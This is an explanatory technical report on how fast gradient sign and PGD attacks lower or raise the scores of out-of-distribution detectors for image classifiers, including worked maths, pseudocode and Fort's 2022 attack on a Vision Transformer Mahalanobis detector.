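# Fast Gradient Sign Method attacks on out-of-distribution and uncertainty scores

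## What are an out-of-distribution score, a threshold and a score histogram?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs unlike a model's training data. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, even when a picture shows something that is not on the list. An OOD detector works alongside the classifier, computing a score for each input and rejecting the input if the score is too high. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel of an image by the same tiny amount, was developed to make classifiers give wrong labels. An attacker can also use it to lower the detector's score so that an unfamiliar picture passes as a familiar one. A detector that works well on unaltered pictures may still be fooled this way.

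Suppose you train a classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, including fish, flowers, trees and household devices. You then give it a photograph of an airplane. CIFAR-100 has no airplane class, so any class the classifier picks will be wrong, but it may still assign that class a high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that the probability of its top class averaged 91%.

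In-distribution data are data like the training set, here the CIFAR-100 test images. Out-distribution data come from another source, and the detector should reject them. The distinction depends on what the picture shows. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution for a classifier trained to recognize dogs.

Researchers often use two test sets as out-distribution data for CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 has images in the same style but of different subjects, in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck). SVHN has digits cropped from street-view photographs of house numbers, which differ in both subject and style. Researchers call CIFAR-10 near OOD and SVHN far OOD, and near OOD is usually much harder to detect. One measure of detection is AUROC, where 50% is chance and 100% is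 perfect. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) put the best earlier AUROC for CIFAR-100 at about 85% against CIFAR-10 and close to 99% against SVHN. They raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 96% with a large pre-trained network, and reached roughly the same score when they did the task by eye.

"Near" and "far" are loose labels. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 very varied classes, Zhang and colleagues grouped the out-distribution sets by how hard they were to detect rather than by subject. Their far group includes the wildlife collection iNaturalist, which *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists as near. Far sets are also not always easier to detect. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) tested a noise-smoothed score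 on a CIFAR-10 classifier and got a lower AUROC against SVHN, a far set (78.80%), than against CIFAR-100, a near one (84.09%).

### The scores

An OOD score is a number $s(x)$ computed from an input $x$. Here, a higher score means the input is less like the training data. All the scores below are post-hoc, meaning they use an already trained network without changing its weights.

The simplest ones start from the classifier's last layer. For an image $x$ and $K$ classes, the network produces $K$ raw numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

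$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline. A familiar image tends to get one probability near 1 and an unfamiliar one tends to get a lower maximum, so the OOD score is the negative of that maximum:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_i p_i(x)$$

Predictive entropy uses all the probabilities instead of the largest one:

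$$s_{\text{ent}}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i(x) \log p_i(x)$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$ (about 4.6 for 100 classes), when every class has an equal share. In practice, entropy and MSP behave similarly. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the probabilities from a uniform distribution, which is $\log K$ minus the entropy, and its results correlated highly with those of MSP.

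Both lose something in the softmax. Adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, so neither MSP nor entropy reflects how large the logits are overall. The energy score keeps that information:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}$$

Some versions divide the logits by a temperature $T$ and multiply the result by $T$; here $T=1$. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with two images and a CIFAR-10 classifier. A CIFAR-10 image got a top probability of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while an SVHN digit got 0.99 and −7.11. The largest logit was about 11 for the first image and about 7 for the second, a gap that barely showed in the softmax probabilities.

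Another family of scores looks one layer further back. Just before the logits, the network represents the image as a long list of numbers, its features, written $z$. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, pass the training images through the network, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class $k$, and estimate one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all the classes share. The score of a new image is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

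$$\text{MD}_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k), \qquad s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_k \text{MD}_k(z)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. The result is strictly a squared distance, and some authors halve it. Squaring and halving change the values but not the ranking of images.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found a weakness here. With CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the out-distribution images stood out only along the 120 directions in which the features varied most. Along the many remaining directions both sets lay about equally far from the class means, and those directions added so much to the total that they drowned the useful part. The remedy was to fit one more Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all the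 training features regardless of class, and to subtract the distance to it:

$$s_{\text{RMD}}(x) = \min_k \left[\text{MD}_k(z) - \text{MD}_0(z)\right]$$

Whatever is common to all the classes roughly cancels. This Relative Mahalanobis distance, which can be negative, compares how well the features fit the best single class with how well they fit the training set as a whole. In that 2021 experiment it raised AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08%. The gain depends on the network. For a large Vision Transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance did slightly better (94.42% against 93.09%).

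The last score needs no classifier trained on the in-distribution images. CLIP is a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, and it returns a similarity between any image and any text. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan gave it two lists of words, the names of the in-distribution classes and the names of the out-distribution classes. With the sign used here, the score is

$$s_{\text{CLIP}}(x) = \max_j \text{CLIP}(x, \text{out}_j) - \max_i \text{CLIP}(x, \text{in}_i)$$

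An airplane photograph matches "airplane" better than any CIFAR-100 class name, so its score is high. In 2021 this score reached an AUROC of 94.8% at separating CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. Comparing it with the other scores is not quite fair, because using it requires someone to know in advance what the unfamiliar images might show.

### A warning about signs

Papers differ in which direction a score runs. Zhang and colleagues use the same direction as this report, as do Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*. Lee and colleagues negate the distance, so a high score means familiar. Liu and colleagues define energy as above, then negate it for detection to match the convention at the time. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, includes a minus sign in the equation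 for the Mahalanobis score but not in the figures, where familiar images score near 1,000 and unfamiliar ones near 2,800.

Mixing up score conventions reverses the meaning of an attack result. Stoica and colleagues use high scores for familiar images, so their "PGD-max" attack on an out-distribution image, which maximises the score, corresponds to lowering the score in this report, where high means unfamiliar. All results below follow this report's convention, whatever the original paper used.

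### From scores to a decision

A score is hard to interpret on its own, because an energy of −7 or a Mahalanobis distance of 1,500 could be ordinary for one network and extreme for another. Researchers therefore score two test sets, for example the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100 and the 10,000 of CIFAR-10. They divide the range of scores into narrow bins and count how many images of each set fall into each bin, which gives two histograms on one axis. With a good detector, the in-distribution histogram lies to the left of the out-distribution histogram and overlaps it little.

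The threshold is a point on the score axis, and the detector rejects every input that scores above it. Engineers set it using only in-distribution data, since they don't know beforehand what unfamiliar inputs will arrive. They usually choose the 95th percentile of the scores of familiar images kept out of training, so the detector wrongly rejects about one familiar image in twenty. The part of the unfamiliar images' histogram to the left of the threshold is the share of those images that the detector wrongly accepts. This share is called the FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance of familiar images, and a lower value is better.

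AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a detector without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of out-distribution images that the detector flags correctly against the share of in-distribution images that it flags wrongly, for every possible threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that the area is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one set scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. Here, that is the probability that an out-distribution image scores higher than an in-distribution one. A value below 50% means that the detector usually scores unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones.

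Suppose five in-distribution images have scores 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, and five out-of-distribution images have scores 6, 7, 9, 10 and 12. Accepting at least 95% of the in-distribution images means accepting all five, so the threshold is 8.

| Out-distribution score | In-distribution scores below it | Decision at threshold 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 of 5 | accept (error) |
| 7 | 4 of 5 | accept (error) |
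| 9 | 5 of 5 | reject |
| 10 | 5 of 5 | reject |
| 12 | 5 of 5 | reject |

Pairing each familiar image with each out-distribution image gives 25 pairs. The out-distribution image has the higher score in 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 23 of them, so AUROC is 23/25, or 92%. FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%. The detector looks excellent by AUROC but poor by FPR95 because one familiar image has a high score (8), which raises the threshold.

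Real detectors show the same gap. Liu and colleagues (2020) compared MSP and energy on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Averaged over six out-distribution sets, the two scores had similar AUROCs, 90.90% for MSP and 91.88% for energy, but their FPR95 values were 51.04% and 33.01%. Stoica and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 84.72% and an FPR95 of 45.77% for their own score on a different CIFAR-10 network. A reader who sees only an AUROC around 90% could easily miss that the detector accepts a third or a half of the unfamiliar images as familiar.

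Reversing the direction of a score doesn't change AUROC as long as the two sets also swap roles. FPR95 is a false positive rate, so it can change depending on which set counts as positive, and papers differ on this. *OpenOOD* (2022) treats the in-distribution images as positive, while its successor by Zhang and colleagues treats the out-distribution images as positive. Read literally, FPR95 under the second choice is the share of familiar images that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In the example above that is 1 in 5, or 20% instead of 40%. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, treats out-distribution images as positive but still sets the threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution images, and this report does the same. Lee and colleagues report the complement, the share of unfamiliar images that the detector catches at the same threshold, so their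 90.9% is an FPR95 of 9.1%.

### The size of a change, and what the attacker knows

An ordinary digital image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one for each colour. Software usually divides these by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The smallest change that an 8-bit image file can record in one colour value is then 1/255, or about 0.004.

An attack adds a perturbation $\delta$, a list of changes with one entry for every colour value. Two norms measure its size:

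$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a perturbation limit of 1/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to one level. The L2 norm combines the changes over the whole image and grows with the number of pixels, so an L2 figure means little without the image size. Fort's Vision Transformer takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, which makes 442,368 colour values. Changing each value by one level gives an L2 norm of about 2.6, and turning an entirely black image white gives about 665. On an original CIFAR image of 32 × 32 pixels, the same one-level change gives only 0.22.

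A limit on pixel changes can also be misread if its units are unclear. Many networks first subtract a mean from the pixel values and divide by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, one brightness level grows from 1/255 to 4/255, so a limit stated on the new scale allows only a quarter of the change that the same number would allow on the original scale.

The remaining condition is what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access has the network's architecture, its weights and the score's formula, and can compute how a small change in each pixel affects the score. For a Mahalanobis score the attacker also needs the class means and the covariance matrix, and for the CLIP score the two word lists. An attacker with black-box access can only submit images and see the outputs. Attackers are unlikely to have white-box access to many deployed systems, but it is more plausible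 when a detector is built on a network that anyone can download. Researchers test with white-box access because a detector that withstands every white-box attack within a given perturbation limit also withstands any attacker who knows less and stays within that limit.

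## How does the fast gradient sign method change a score instead of a label?

An attacker with white-box access can compute a gradient, which has one number for every colour value in the image. Each number is the rate at which some output of the network rises or falls as that colour value increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the gradient of the training loss to make classifiers give wrong labels. The loss $J(x,y)$ is the quantity that training reduces. For a softmax classifier it is usually $-\log p_y(x)$, which is large when the correct class $y$ has a low probability. FGSM raises it in one step:

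$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

The sign function turns every positive entry of the gradient into +1 and every negative entry into −1, so each colour value moves up or down by the same amount, $\epsilon$. The attacker computes the gradient once, using backpropagation, which is also used in training. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) calls the method "fast" because it needs no repetition.

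Goodfellow and colleagues derived the formula from a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. If you move each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. This growth increases with $n$ while the limit on each input stays the same, so in a large image many invisible changes can add up to a big change in the output. They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work, and their 2014 results were consistent with this. The error rate of a linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% after an FGSM step with $\epsilon = 0.25$, a quarter of the range from black to white. They also showed a photograph that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, labelled differently after a step of about one brightness level.

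An appendix to the same paper comes close to an attack on a detector, using "rubbish class" inputs, which a person would put in none of the classes. Goodfellow and colleagues gave 1,000 images of random noise to a network trained on CIFAR-10. For 93.4% of them, the network gave some class a probability above 50%, but that class was never airplane. They then tried to make the network predict a chosen class by adding a multiple of the gradient of that class's probability to the noise. One such step worked every time for "frog" and "truck", 24.7% of the time for "airplane", and 75.3% of the time on average over the ten classes. They also trained a network on handwritten digits until it gave no confident answers on plain noise, but a gradient sign step applied to the noise still fooled it. The appendix doesn't give the size of the step, so it's unclear from these results how small a change would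 be enough.

### Replacing the loss by the score

To attack a detector, replace the loss by the OOD score $s$. An out-to-in attack lowers the score of an unfamiliar image, and an in-to-out attack raises the score of a familiar one:

$$x'_{\text{out-to-in}} = x - \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x s(x)\big), \qquad x'_{\text{in-to-out}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x s(x)\big)$$

In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) define success by the threshold $\tau$. An out-to-in attack succeeds if the altered image scores at or below $\tau$, and an in-to-out attack succeeds if it scores above $\tau$. Earlier attacks on labels also used the minus sign. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives a version of FGSM that subtracts the step to lower the loss for a wrong label that the attacker has chosen.

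The attack on the score needs no label, because the score depends only on the image. The loss $J(x,y)$ also depends on a correct class $y$, which an unfamiliar image doesn't have. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) calls an attack on the detector's own score "end-to-end", to distinguish it from an attack on the underlying classifier.

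### Why use only the sign of the gradient?

Write $g_i$ for the $i$-th entry of the score's gradient at $x$. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the score is approximately linear:

$$s(x+\delta) \approx s(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Suppose that no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size. The lowest possible value of $g_i\delta_i$ is then $-\epsilon|g_i|$, and choosing $\delta_i = -\epsilon\,\text{sign}(g_i)$ achieves it. Each colour value has its own limit, so a large change to one leaves the room for the others untouched, and the attacker can make the best choice for all of them at once. The total change is

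$$-\epsilon\sum_i |g_i| = -\epsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

where $\|g\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the sizes of the entries. No other perturbation within the limit lowers the linear approximation further.

Take an image of three grey pixels, with gradient (4, −1, 0.5) and a limit of 0.01.

| Pixel | Gradient | Change to the pixel | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −0.01 | −0.040 |
| 2 | −1 | +0.01 | −0.010 |
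| 3 | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Total | | | −0.055 |

The L1 norm of the gradient is 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 5.5, so the sign step would lower the score by 0.01 × 5.5 = 0.055. A step along the gradient itself, scaled so that the first pixel changes by 0.01, would change the other two by only 0.0025 and 0.00125. It would lower the score by 0.043, because it leaves most of the allowance for those two pixels unused.

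Under an L2 limit, the sign step is no longer the most effective. The sign step in the example has an L2 norm of 0.0173. A step of the same L2 norm along the gradient itself lowers the score by 0.072, but it changes the first pixel by 0.0167, well over the L-infinity limit. So if a paper reports a sign attack's results against the L2 norm, an attacker with the same L2 limit could probably do better.

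Pixels in real images also have a minimum and maximum brightness. If a black pixel would have to become darker to lower the score, it contributes nothing, and the linear approximation falls by less than $\epsilon\|g\|_1$.

### How does this compare with random noise?

Suppose someone moves every colour value by $\epsilon$ but picks each direction by tossing a coin. The average effect on the linearised score is zero, because rises and falls are equally likely. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of the effect, is

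$$\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

In the three-pixel example, the random shift has a standard deviation of 0.042, not much less than the FGSM shift of 0.055. With only three pixels, one random choice of signs in eight is the best one. The ratio of the FGSM shift to this standard deviation is $\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2$, which equals $\sqrt{d}$ if all $d$ entries of the gradient have the same size. In that case, the FGSM shift would be about 665 times the standard deviation for a 384 × 384 image, which has 442,368 colour values, and about 55 times for a 32 × 32 CIFAR image.

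Assuming equal entries gives the largest possible ratio. If the entries follow a normal distribution around zero, the ratio for the larger image is about 531. If one entry outweighs all the others together, as in a detector that reacts to a single pixel, the ratio falls towards 1. The comparison also assumes the score stays linear over the whole step.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) derives the absolute sizes for a network with standard random starting weights, where each gradient entry is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. A random perturbation then shifts the output by about $\epsilon$ whatever the size of the image, while the sign attack shifts it by about $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. For the large image and a limit of 1/255, the random perturbation shifts the output by about 0.004 and the sign attack by about 2.6. Training changes the weights,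 so these numbers may not hold for a trained detector.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that training a handwritten-digit classifier on images with random noise gave it little protection against FGSM. A network trained on images with random changes of $\pm\epsilon$ still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 17.9% for a similar network trained on FGSM images.

### The gradient of each score

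The attacker needs the gradient of the score that the detector uses. All the scores in the previous section have one, except at points where the top class or the nearest class mean changes. The formulas show how the attack changes the features or logits.

For the energy score, the gradient is an average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities:

$$\nabla s_{\text{energy}} = -\sum_{i} p_i\,\nabla f_i$$

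An out-to-in attack therefore raises the logits, especially the largest one. If the top class $m$ has nearly all the probability, the gradient is close to $-\nabla f_m$ and doesn't vanish.

For the Mahalanobis distance, let $J_z$ be the matrix of derivatives of the features $z$ with respect to the colour values, and let $k$ be the nearest class:

$$\nabla s_{\text{Maha}} = 2\,J_z^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

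The attack moves the features towards the nearest class mean, with most weight on the directions in which the training features vary little. The gradient tends to be larger for images that start far from the mean. For the Relative Mahalanobis distance, the attacker subtracts a second term of the same form, $2J_z^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$, from the gradient. For the CLIP score, the gradient is the difference between two similarity gradients, so an out-to-in step moves the image away from the best-matching out-distribution word and towards the best-matching in-distribution word. Energy and Mahalanobis distance are still in use, for example in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026).

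MSP is more awkward. Its gradient is

$$\nabla s_{\text{MSP}} = -p_m(1-p_m)\Big(\nabla f_m - \sum_{j\neq m} q_j\,\nabla f_j\Big), \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_m}$$

The factor in front is 0.25 when the top probability is 0.5 and about 0.0001 when it is 0.9999. A softmax is saturated when one class has almost all the probability. Even large changes in the logits then hardly move the score.

A very small gradient would not matter to FGSM in exact arithmetic, because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign. But computers round numbers. If every rival logit is at least 20 below the top one, each rival has a probability of about two in a billion or less, and a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers stores the top probability as exactly 1. Parts of the gradient are lost to rounding, and with a much larger gap every entry becomes zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the image doesn't change. *Reliable evaluation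 of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes this failure for the cross-entropy loss. A tester who doesn't notice it might wrongly conclude that the detector is robust.

The flat region of the score hinders in-to-out attacks on MSP most, because they start from familiar images on which the classifier is already confident. An out-to-in attack usually starts from a lower top probability and reaches the flat region only when the score is close to its minimum of −1.

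Attackers avoid the problem by working with the logits. For MSP, they can replace the score by

$$-\Big(f_m - \log\sum_{j\neq m} e^{f_j}\Big) = -\log\frac{p_m}{1-p_m}$$

This quantity ranks images exactly as MSP does. Its gradient is the MSP gradient without the factor $p_m(1-p_m)$, which shrinks toward zero as $p_m$ approaches 1. Removing this positive factor leaves the sign of each entry unchanged, so the FGSM step is the same. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compared seven objectives for attacks on labels, and the most effective was a difference between two logits. For detectors that depend on how evenly the probabilities are spread, Lyons Keenan and colleagues use $\log\sum_k e^{f_k}$ minus the average logit. Raising it makes the probabilities less even, which makes the image look familiar to the detector.

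A substitute of this kind has to match the detector. Lyons Keenan and colleagues warn that their logit attack is not designed for the Relative Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't measure evenness, and that it may make detectors based on that distance look more robust than they are. A score can also contain parts that are hard to differentiate. *TriScore* (2026) combines an energy term with two others, one of which divides by the squared length of a gradient. To avoid second derivatives, the paper's attack recomputes this divisor at every step but treats it as a constant when computing the attack gradient. The other two terms need no approximation.

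### One step, repeated steps and PGD

The three procedures below use the same sign step. In each, `direction` is −1 for an out-to-in attack and +1 for an in-to-out attack. The function `clip(v, low, high)` works on each colour value separately, replacing values below `low` with `low` and values above `high` with `high`.

```
ONE STEP (FGSM)
    g     = gradient of s at x
    x_adv = x + direction * epsilon * sign(g)
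    x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)

REPEATED SIGN STEPS
    x_adv = x
    repeat T times:
        g     = gradient of s at x_adv
        x_adv = x_adv + direction * step_size * sign(g)
        x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)

PROJECTED GRADIENT DESCENT (PGD)
    x_adv = x + random numbers between -epsilon and +epsilon
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)
    repeat T times:
        g     = gradient of s at x_adv
        x_adv = x_adv + direction * step_size * sign(g)
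        x_adv = clip(x_adv, x - epsilon, x + epsilon)
        x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)
```

In the repeated versions, the attacker computes a new gradient after every step. PGD adds a projection, which returns the image to the permitted region whenever a step takes it outside. For example, if a colour value starts at 0.500 under an L-infinity limit of 0.010 and a step takes it to 0.512, the projection sets it to 0.510.

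The random start is optional. Kurakin and colleagues' "basic iterative method" starts from the unaltered image but otherwise matches the PGD procedure above. They changed each colour value by one level per step and took 20 steps, enough to reach their limit of 16 levels.

### When does one step fail?

Repeating the step doesn't help when the score is linear, because the gradient is the same everywhere and the first full-sized step is already the best one. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) makes this point about linear models, for which PGD reduces to FGSM. Repeated steps can help only if the score is curved, so that the gradient changes along the way.

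The Mahalanobis score is a squared distance, so it is a curved function of the pixels even if the features respond linearly to them. For one pixel with value $x$ and a class mean of 0, the score is $s = x^2$, ignoring the limits on brightness. At $x = 0.3$ the score is 0.09 and the gradient is 0.6.

| Step size | Linear forecast of the score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | −0.09 | 0 |
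| 0.7 | −0.33 | 0.16 |

The largest step passes the class mean and finishes on the other side with a higher score than it started with. Three steps of 0.1 reach the mean exactly. If the step size doesn't land on the mean, repeated steps eventually jump back and forth across it, because a sign step doesn't shrink as the gradient does. The attacker should therefore keep the lowest-scoring image found along the way. For a given class mean and linear features, the score's curvature always makes the linear forecast overestimate how much an out-to-in attack lowers the score and underestimate how much an in-to-out attack raises it.

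An attack can also stall. In this example the gradient is zero at $x = 0$, so an in-to-out attack that starts exactly at the class mean does not move unless a random start shifts it first. A saturated softmax has the same effect, as do defences that create flat regions without useful gradients.

The linear explanation of FGSM assumes that a network is close to linear over the distance of an FGSM step. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the logits of one digit image along the FGSM direction and found long straight stretches. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption by computing exactly where a network's linear pieces begin and end. The original image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than paths in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption. That is a fair objection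 to strict linearity, but FGSM needs only the signs of the larger gradient entries to stay mostly the same, which can happen even when the path crosses many boundaries, if the bends are small.

Gradients don't stay the same over longer distances. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues tried to change the labels that the classifier Inception v3 gave to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A single step halved the accuracy at the smallest limit, which let each pixel change by at most 2 levels out of 255. Raising the limit to 32 levels made almost no further difference, and beyond that the accuracy fell mainly because the noise destroyed the pictures. Repeated steps confused the classifier more often and with finer changes, up to a limit of about 48 levels. *Adversarial Machine Learning Phases of Matter* (2019) gives the usual explanation, that the gradient may change significantly during a large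 step.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD on the classification loss from many random starting points around the same image to see how much a longer search gains. The loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps, and even 100,000 starts led to similar final values. As the limit on perturbation size grew, the successful perturbations lined up less with the gradient at the original image, and some pointed against it. These results made PGD a standard test for classifiers, but they concern the classification loss. An OOD score built from features and a covariance matrix could have a different shape.

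A single step may also be less reliable on unfamiliar images. Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) found in *Gradient Short-Circuit* that the gradients that strengthen the predicted class point in consistent directions around a familiar image but in conflicting directions around an unfamiliar one. Their aim was to improve detection. If the gradient of the OOD score behaves the same way, an out-to-in attack will be less reliable with a single step than an in-to-out attack, and will benefit more from recomputing the gradient.

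Recent tests of detectors use attacks with many steps. Stoica and colleagues (2026) run PGD over a range of perturbation limits. *TriScore* uses 40 steps at a limit of 4/255 on 2,000 familiar images for each network. Its attack aims both to make the classifier give a wrong label and to keep the OOD score low, so here the attacker needs the correct label. The attack scales the gradients of the two aims to the same length before combining them, since otherwise the larger gradient could outweigh the smaller one.

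### Why "FGSM" often means more than one step

Each round of a repeated attack is a smaller FGSM step, so several names for the attack include "FGSM". *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists "Iterative FGSM" and "I-FGSM" as other names for the basic iterative method, and Mądry and colleagues write FGSM$^k$ for the multi-step version. Some authors call it just "FGSM". The name also doesn't imply an attack on a detector, since some detectors, such as *VMF-GOS* (2026), take a small gradient sign step themselves before they score an image.

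To compare two results, you need the number of steps, the step size and the perturbation limit. The symbol $\epsilon$ can stand for either of the last two. Fort, for example, calls a 2022 attack on a Vision Transformer the Fast Gradient Sign Method and uses $\epsilon$ for the step size. In the main comparison of scores, the attack took 30 steps of 0.0003. One step is less than a tenth of a brightness level, and all 30 can move a colour value by at most 0.009, or about 2.3 levels.

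## What did the attack do to a strong Vision Transformer detector?

In January 2022, Fort used gradient sign steps to attack one of the strongest OOD detectors of the time. On unaltered images, the detector separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 97.98%, slightly above the roughly 96% a person had reached by eye. Changing the colour values of the CIFAR-10 images by at most one brightness level lowered the AUROC to 41.33%, which is worse than chance. Undefended detectors still fail in newer tests. In 2026, Stoica and colleagues lowered the AUROC of a detector called fDBD to 30.40% on CIFAR-100, though their attack could change each value by up to four levels.

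### The detector

Fort used ViT-L/16, a large Vision Transformer that cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and processes them as a sequence. The network had first learned to classify photographs from ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, and was then fine-tuned, or trained further, on CIFAR-100. The OOD score was the Mahalanobis distance.

Both pre-training and fine-tuning matter for a detector of this kind. In 2021 Fort and colleagues plotted the features of two CIFAR-100 classes, sunflowers and turtles, and one CIFAR-10 class, automobiles. In a small convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-100, the three groups overlapped and the automobiles had low distances to the familiar classes. A Vision Transformer trained only on ImageNet-21k kept the groups apart, but the automobiles' distances didn't stand out. After fine-tuning, the familiar classes formed tight clusters and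 the automobiles lay far from them. The network's design also seemed to matter. A smaller Vision Transformer, ViT-B/16, reached an AUROC of 95.53%, while a convolutional network with the same kind of pre-training reached 81.71%.

The mistakes that such a detector made on unaltered images were often understandable. Among the CIFAR-10 images with the lowest distances, Fort and colleagues found a fox labeled as a cat and a kangaroo labeled as a deer, followed by automobiles and trucks that resembled the buses and streetcars of CIFAR-100. Some of the SVHN digits with low distances were so wiggly that they looked like worms. An attacked image can fool the detector without resembling a CIFAR-100 class.

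ViT-L/16 takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, so Fort first enlarged each 32 × 32 CIFAR image, spreading every original pixel over an area of about 12 × 12 pixels. He then attacked the enlarged image, so the attack could change 442,368 colour values instead of 3,072 and add patterns much finer than a CIFAR image can contain. Restricting the attack to the original pixels made it far weaker.

### Three images

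Fort first showed the attack on single images and marked their scores on the histograms of the two test sets. The CIFAR-100 histogram peaks near 1,000, and the CIFAR-10 histogram peaks near 2,800.

The first of these values is roughly what the formula predicts. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is the average of $(z_i-\mu_{y_i})(z_i-\mu_{y_i})^{\top}$ over the $N$ training images, where $y_i$ is the class of image $i$. The average distance of a training image from its own class mean is therefore

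$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\mu_{y_i})^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z_i-\mu_{y_i}) = \text{tr}\big(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma\big) = d$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $d$ is the number of features. ViT-L/16 has 1,024 features. Test images will differ a little from training images, and the detector uses the nearest class mean rather than the correct one, but familiar images should still score somewhere near 1,000.

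| Image | Score before | Score after | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane (CIFAR-10) | about 2,800 | about 600 | below the CIFAR-100 mode |
| Crab (CIFAR-100) | about 1,000 | about 2,800 | at the CIFAR-10 mode |
| Digit (SVHN) | about 3,000 | about 1,000 | at the CIFAR-100 mode |

The airplane is an example of an out-to-in attack. It started as a typical CIFAR-10 image and ended about 400 points below the CIFAR-100 mode, so by this score it looked more familiar than a typical CIFAR-100 photograph. This is possible because real photographs of one class vary, which puts their average score near 1,000. The attack only lowers the distance to a class mean, which has a minimum of zero, so it can push the score below the range of most familiar images.

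The airplane's score fell by about 2,200 points, an average of about 0.005 points for each of the image's 442,368 colour values. If the score were linear, random changes of the same size would typically move it by only 3 or 4 points, based on the ratios of 665 and 531 worked out earlier for an image of this size. This estimate is rough because the Mahalanobis score is not linear and the attack took many steps. Fort reports no test with random noise to check it.

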